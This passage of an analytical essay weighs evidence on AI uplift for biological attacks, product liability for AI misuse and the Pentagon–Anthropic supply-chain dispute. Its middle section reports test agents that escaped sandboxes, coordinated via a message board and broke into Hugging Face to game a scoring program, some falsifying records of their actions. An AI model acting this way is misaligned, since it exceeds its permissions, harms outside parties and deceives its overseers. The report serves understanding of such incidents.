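2. describe how large the risk already is without open models;
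3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. For example, it is not enough to show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, because the same information may be on Wikipedia. They add that an incomplete study may still be right.

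The framework sometimes counts against openness. People could fake sexual images with Photoshop long before AI, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judge the marginal risk to be considerable. They judge the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders can use the models too. They also say that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release or cover risks nobody has thought of.

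The answer at the fourth step depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of completing some laboratory task alone, 5% with the internet, 6% with the internet and the best existing open-weight model, and 7% with the new model. The new model adds 6 percentage points over working alone, 2 over using the internet, and 1 over using the internet and the existing model.

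The comparison with no help is a poor measure of risk, because almost every attacker can use the internet. The comparison with the internet measures how much AI models in general have helped attackers. A company deciding whether to publish a new model's weights should rely mostly on the comparison with existing open models, which attackers will have either way. It should also consider that many small additions can add up to a large one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds a comparison with the best closed models, and would require the most testing for an open release that surpasses them. It also warns that a comparison made at release can go out of date, because users may later fine-tune the model.

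### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

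The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

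Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

Nine completions are too few to show much about the size of the effect. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the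 odds of success.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. If the true success rate with models had been anywhere near 40%, it would have been practically impossible for only four of 77 people to finish. The result does not show that models are useless in a laboratory.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that the models helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose it after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. Alternative versions gave broadly similar results.

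The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet-only group completed the step. This may matter more for a real attacker than the final success rate, because he could work for longer than eight weeks. But the extra time would also help an attacker with only the internet.

The trial provides little evidence that small advantages multiply over a long project. If success at one task had no connection with success at the others, making each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make success at all three about 2.7 times as likely. The same statistical model estimated the benefit for the whole core sequence at 1.32 times, probably in part because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the next.

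How much a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 matters depends on the attacker's initial chance of success. Multiplying a 6.6% chance by 1.32 adds about 2 percentage points, twice the increase that produced 10,000 expected deaths in the earlier example. If a novice attacker's real chance is one in a million, the same ratio adds almost nothing. The trial did not measure that real chance, because its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project.

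More than half of the novices in the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Similarly, in a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people and basic laboratory tasks, everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model, and there was no sign of uplift. If tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people thought, novices are somewhat more dangerous than expected, but models also have less of a barrier to remove.

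A third laboratory study suggests that models help more. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in this kind of laboratory before, tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet.

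If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would turn up about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The paper gives the internet group's total after second attempts as three, but its account of the attempts adds up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small to produce a significant result. They think future studies should concentrate on how people use a model and where they go wrong, because people differ too much for small trials to average out the differences.

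### Written tests and attack plans

Models have done much better on written tests. The non-profit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires picking every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists get only about 22% of the questions right, even in their own specialities. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year.

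Forecasts have been too low for how well models do on tests and too high for how well novices do in the laboratory with their help, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions about either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later tests showed that it already had. Before the laboratory trial, other specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did.

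*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use the biology knowledge in AI models. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave participants eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

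In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.5 times as high. The study's main figure, that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, so the estimate may depend a good deal on who they were.

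The table sets these scores beside the laboratory results.

| Study and task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: insulin precursor, first attempt | 20% | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
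| Zhang and colleagues: long virology problem, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Planning exercises resemble an attack more than test questions do, because participants write a whole plan for experts to grade. Their results have been mixed. RAND ran one with models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without a model. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's study to better models.

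*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the change is general. In a large pre-release evaluation at Amazon, people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model from the start, and others used it only to revise a plan they had already made. The researchers decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed one only for radiological attacks. Amazon may have tested a model weaker at biology than Claude, and the two companies used different rules, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

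None of these plans was put into practice. A grader can spot a missing step in a plan, but cannot tell whether its writer would have the patience or skill to carry it out.

### Why test scores run ahead of bench work

Part of the gap appears before anyone enters a laboratory. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2%, but novices using models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on many of their tests. Novices overruled good answers or failed to get them from the model.

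The laboratory trial supports the same conclusion. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write most test questions in technical language that already contains much of the diagnosis, whereas a beginner may know only that the cells look wrong.

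Beginners also have trouble noticing bad advice. In the DNA task, models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and supplies, mistakes an expert might have caught. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were not correct any more often.

Some skills may be easier to pick up by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a form of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. The model often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The written test results may not show this weakness. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test because they need images.

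These obstacles will probably shrink. People are getting more practice with models, and future systems may monitor experiments by camera or operate laboratory machines. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that current models could do. No laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published.

The trial may be a better guide to open-weight models. If these are less than a year behind the best closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as those in the trial. Publishing another model that capable would add little risk, whatever the true benefit to novices. Developers need to know what a much better model would add, but nobody has tested that in a laboratory.

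### "It is already on the internet"

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. It also pointed out that an attacker needs more than information. This was a good summary of the evidence in 2024.

The argument has weakened since then, because a public fact is of little use to someone who cannot find it or does not know that it matters. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking one question and hunting for the pieces yourself. The American government took a similar view when it withheld the Livermore physicists' list of unclassified sources.

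The last row of the table gives some support to Götting. In that task, both groups received the published paper on which the problem was based, and the group with models did no better. It seems that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and combining the right material, and that this value largely disappears once somebody supplies the material. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants and some models refused to help.

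Models can also find a user's mistakes, which a website cannot do. Zhang and colleagues analysed the written answers and found that major corrections were much more common among people with models. They think these corrections may explain the higher scores better than the models' explanations do. But participants most often chose conceptual explanations as the most useful kind of help (35%), and only 12% chose error detection. The estimated increase in corrections is also very imprecise, and could be anywhere from 6 to 67 percentage points.

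A model might also suggest something its user had not thought to ask about, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. The main trials could not detect this, because Hong and colleagues told participants what to make, and Gupta and colleagues assigned each person both a weapon and a target. The studies therefore measure how well a model helps someone who already has a goal, and may miss part of the risk. Götting also thinks researchers know less about the operational side of an attack than about the laboratory work. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, for instance, could have killed many more people if the cult had planned the release better.

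A sceptic can reply that lack of motive, rather than lack of skill, holds most people back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in the same article that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use them. This is more reassuring about trained biologists than about models. If the few people who want to cause mass death mostly lack the training, giving it to everyone would bring skill and motive together. Amodei makes this argument and worries that there are many malicious people of average ability, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

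Because the evidence is so uncertain, much depends on who has to prove their case. Zhang and colleagues want governments and developers either to show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards before wide release. Kapoor and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on people who claim that open models are dangerous. Anthropic has acted more as Zhang and colleagues recommend. It added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It called this a precaution and says that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

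That standard seems reasonable for a company that can filter a closed model and loosen the filter later. It is harder for open-weight developers, because a trial of a few hundred people can't prove that a model adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, and a release is permanent.

### Working scientists who used Claude

The trials all tested people with little training, but the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists. Besides the chikungunya proposal, Singh lists one case of research on adapting bird flu to mammals, one on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two on toxins.

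The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning studies, analysing data and writing. The work was still at an early stage and included the genetics of airborne transmission. It had the same possible uses, good and bad, as the H5N1 research. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reports that in every case Anthropic suspected either a government or military connection in a restricted country or deliberate concealment of location and identity.

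Even so, Anthropic regards the cases as evidence of what the models can do, not as proof that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The toxin research shows why intent is hard to judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure medicine developed from snake venom. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes, which could present their work as ordinary research.

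Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. This count is some evidence of how many people ask, but little evidence of *s*, the share with hostile intent, because some or all of the 35 may have been harmless.

It gives even less information about *u*. Nobody knows how far these scientists would have got without Claude, and a trained virologist could presumably have planned the studies anyway. A model might still save such a person months of work or supply a skill from a neighbouring field, but the novice trials cannot show whether it does. For a state programme that already has laboratories and staff, this kind of help could matter more than anything a model can teach a beginner.

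Anthropic's non-biological cases suggest that uplift is larger where the work is mostly software. Anthropic describes criminals who used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It believes lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic had no comparison group for this judgement, but the attacks did happen, whereas the biology cases stopped at research.

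A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. The group then test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

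## Who answers when a model is misused or acts by itself

The tool view assumes that the user chooses the harmful act. That assumption holds for the criminals who used AI agents to steal data from a software company, because they picked the target. The tool view is harder to apply when an agent attacks a target that nobody gave it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a particular piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another. Nobody asked them to touch another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release.

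OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and then to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

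METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research, another research group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents well established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly.

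Most of the agents had already found the correct flag by a shortcut. But they inferred that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face, apparently for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program never made this check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although all the cases it noticed were small tests.

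METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but these limits make it little help in deciding whether OpenAI was careless.

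### Malfunctioning tool, negligent operator or agent

OpenAI's own explanation partly supports the idea that the models malfunctioned. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not behave as their developers wanted, as much as a failure of security. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. If a defect like this caused the break-in, the maker is to blame, and under American product law a maker can sometimes be liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution.

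But a broken tool usually does its job badly. These models were good at hacking, the skill OpenAI wanted to measure, but they used it on the wrong target.

OpenAI also operated the models, and there is fairly strong evidence that it did so carelessly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team repaired the shared service after an outage, and OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing there.

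OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

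In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the isolated computers, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent would ask what a reasonable company would have done in June, without the findings of August's investigation. The late-May sighting would probably count heavily against OpenAI, because by then the escape was no longer hypothetical.

The word "agent" captures behavior that talk of defects and carelessness leaves out. The models divided up the work, made plans no person had given them and disagreed about tactics. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

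A model cannot pay damages or go to prison, so a court that blamed the model alone would leave the victim without compensation and give every developer an excuse. The law has older ways to deal with this problem. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, however strong the cage was, and the court does not have to decide whether the tiger was at fault. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but often not for those an employee commits while pursuing personal business. A company whose AI agents had abandoned their assigned task might try the same defence.

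| How a court describes the model | Who pays | What the victim has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning tool | Its maker | A defect in the model caused the harm |
| Tool in careless hands | Whoever ran it | The operator failed to take reasonable care |
| Something like an employee | Whoever set it to work | The model did wrong in the course of its task |
| Something like a tiger | Whoever kept it | The model caused the harm |

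"Negligent operator" seems to fit the July incident best, because the most damaging facts are what OpenAI's staff knew and which safeguards they left off. The label matters less than usual here, since OpenAI both made and ran the models and would pay under almost any of these rules. It would matter a great deal if a hospital had licensed the same model and the agents had escaped from the hospital's computers. The hospital might have followed every instruction and had no way to know about the training problem, which is a good argument for making the developer pay.

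Howard could count OpenAI as the user, but OpenAI chose only to take a risk, not to carry out the attack. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Punishing whoever misuses the tool therefore does little in a case like this one. If anyone has to pay, it will probably be under the civil law on carelessness and defective products.

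### Products that people misuse

Most American product liability law comes from the states. A maker can be liable for a flaw in a particular item, a missing warning, or a defective design. The American Law Institute published a widely used test for defective design in 1998. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

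The maker must also consider some kinds of misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it did not make cars to crash into things. The appeals court ruled that crashes are foreseeable, though unintended, so a car maker must take reasonable care to design a car that does not make crash injuries worse.

Courts are much more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when the misuse is a deliberate crime. In 1993 a gunman on a Long Island train used bullets designed to expand on impact, and victims sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997) because the bullets had worked as intended and so were not defective. This reasoning would help the developer of a general-purpose model less. No developer intends its model to help with a biological weapon, so a victim could argue that such help is a design defect and that a competitor's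 filter is the reasonable alternative.

A victim might first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to pick and eat. The appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, partly because the fear of lawsuits would discourage authors. It contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart, so *Winter* does not settle how courts should treat it.

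### Video recorders, file sharing and guns

Supporters of the tool view can point to *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because some owners used it to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, even though Sony knew that some customers would break the law. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

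*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited this protection. Grokster distributed file-sharing software that people used overwhelmingly to copy music and films illegally. The software also had lawful uses, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that promotes a device for infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. The evidence included Grokster's efforts to attract users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. Grokster had also not tried to filter out infringing files, although the court said that this alone would not have been enough.

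*Sony* and *Grokster* were both copyright cases, so they do not bind a court in a case about injuries. If judges borrowed their reasoning, the developer of a general-purpose model would resemble Sony, and someone who advertised a model on criminal forums for writing scam emails would resemble Grokster. The court in *Sony* stressed that the company's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in roughly the same position, but a company that runs a chatbot deals with its users at every request and can cut them off, so *Sony* is a much weaker precedent for it.

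Gun makers have stronger protection. After American cities sued the industry, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One of its exceptions covers companies that knowingly break laws on how they sell or market guns. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on this exception, and in 2022 the insurers of the gun maker Remington agreed to pay them $73 million. Mexico also relied on it, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its claim in 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that American gun makers helped dealers sell to traffickers.

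The act is a mixed precedent for the tool view. It blames the criminal, as Perault would, but Congress passed it because the industry feared that ordinary law would not reliably do the same. AI developers have no comparable statute. A separate law protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it may not protect AI developers, because a chatbot composes its own answers.

### Chatbots in court

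The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies test whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product whose design can be defective. They concern harm to the user, so they do not directly address who is liable when a user attacks someone else.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, which imitate fictional characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, an argument related to Bernstein's about source code. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this at such an early stage and let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations, a distinction similar to the one in *Winter*.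 She also let claims continue against Google, which had links to the company and its founders.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they and several other families who had sued had agreed to settle. The terms are private. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and a ruling that lets a case continue is weak authority for later courts.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old claim that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safety measures, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

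This legal defence relies on the tool view, and its success will probably depend on foreseeability. If OpenAI could foresee that distressed teenagers would get around the safeguards, the terms of use may not protect it much, just as General Motors could not defend itself by arguing that cars are not meant to crash. The case was still pending in early 2026, and more families had filed similar claims. In another lawsuit, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her claims that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. That case is closer to misuse because the victim was not the user.

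The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Such warnings are likely to protect a developer much less when the harm is physical and the user is a child.

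### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued on economic grounds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, often called the least-cost avoider.

Suppose that 1,000 small businesses use an AI agent to pay their bills, and each loses an average of $500 a year, or $500,000 in total, because the agent sometimes pays a fake invoice. The developer could prevent these losses with an automatic check that costs $50,000 a year. Each business could instead check its invoices by hand for $300 a year, or $300,000 in total. If the developer is liable, it will add the automatic check, but if the businesses have to bear the losses, they will check by hand and spend $250,000 more than necessary.

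The answer changes if the developer's check would cost $2 million, perhaps because only the businesses know who their real suppliers are. It would then be cheaper to leave the losses with the businesses, because a liable developer would pay for the losses rather than prevent them, and the businesses would have no reason to check their invoices.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was probably the least-cost avoider, because it already had the monitoring software and only needed to switch it on. The least-cost avoider for a closed model is often the company that runs it, while for an open-weight model it may be the person who connects the model to other software.

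The principle works poorly for deliberate attacks. An attacker could prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking, but liability will not deter one who does not care about being sued. It is more useful to compare the parties who would respond to liability, such as the developer, the company hosting the model and the laboratory that sells DNA.

Liability also fails when the harm is larger than those responsible can pay for, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in the 1980s. If a company worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Liability alone is therefore a poor way to prevent a pandemic, even if courts apply it perfectly, and this is a fairly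 strong argument for requiring some precautions in advance.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Developers who may have to answer for how people use their models have a reason to rule out some uses in advance. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether a developer may rule out legal uses when the buyer is the government.

The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing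 these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a use might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it.

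Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never have a veto over it. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence contracts, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged the designation in two courts.

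The Pentagon's position has some merit. Elected officials answer to voters for how the country fights, and Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Anthropic was declining to sell a particular product for a purpose it considered the product unfit for, not trying to forbid the government to build autonomous weapons. Makers of ladders and medicines do much the same when they warn against certain uses, and product law encourages them to.

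A supplier that gave in might be protected from some lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. It is unclear how this test would apply to a general-purpose model that the government bought largely unmodified.

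### What the judges decided

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. Her order (Lin, 2026) restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the announcements, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied the law behind one of the two designations, a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes her view that a vendor does not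 become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

As MeriTalk explains, Lin's ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier by lawful means, and in June an official said that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors. But the ruling does not let the government use this law to ruin a seller for refusing to drop its conditions.

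An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. The court declined to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas the law in the California case is about adversaries. The majority held that no hostile intent was necessary. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

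Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The Pentagon feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The incident in the California record seems weak support for this fear. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

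The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is a neutral tool. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. On this view, the maker's choices stay in the product and affect what the user can do with it. The Pentagon, which had asked for a tool that leaves every lawful choice to the user, successfully argued that Claude might not do that.

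The ruling could also affect other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company becomes a security risk if it says it will cut off service over unpaid bills. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get the company designated a supply chain risk. The court's defenders could reply that an army has to know before a battle whether its equipment will work, whatever the supplier's motives. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon.

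Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings before, as he writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, and the second remains in force. Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic's two exclusions were wise. The courts also did not decide whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply a model for uses the company considers unsafe, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to do so.

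## Whether dangerous capabilities can be withheld, and at what cost

No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so many people who hold the hazard view want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from attackers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out a plan for doing this, which they call nonproliferation.

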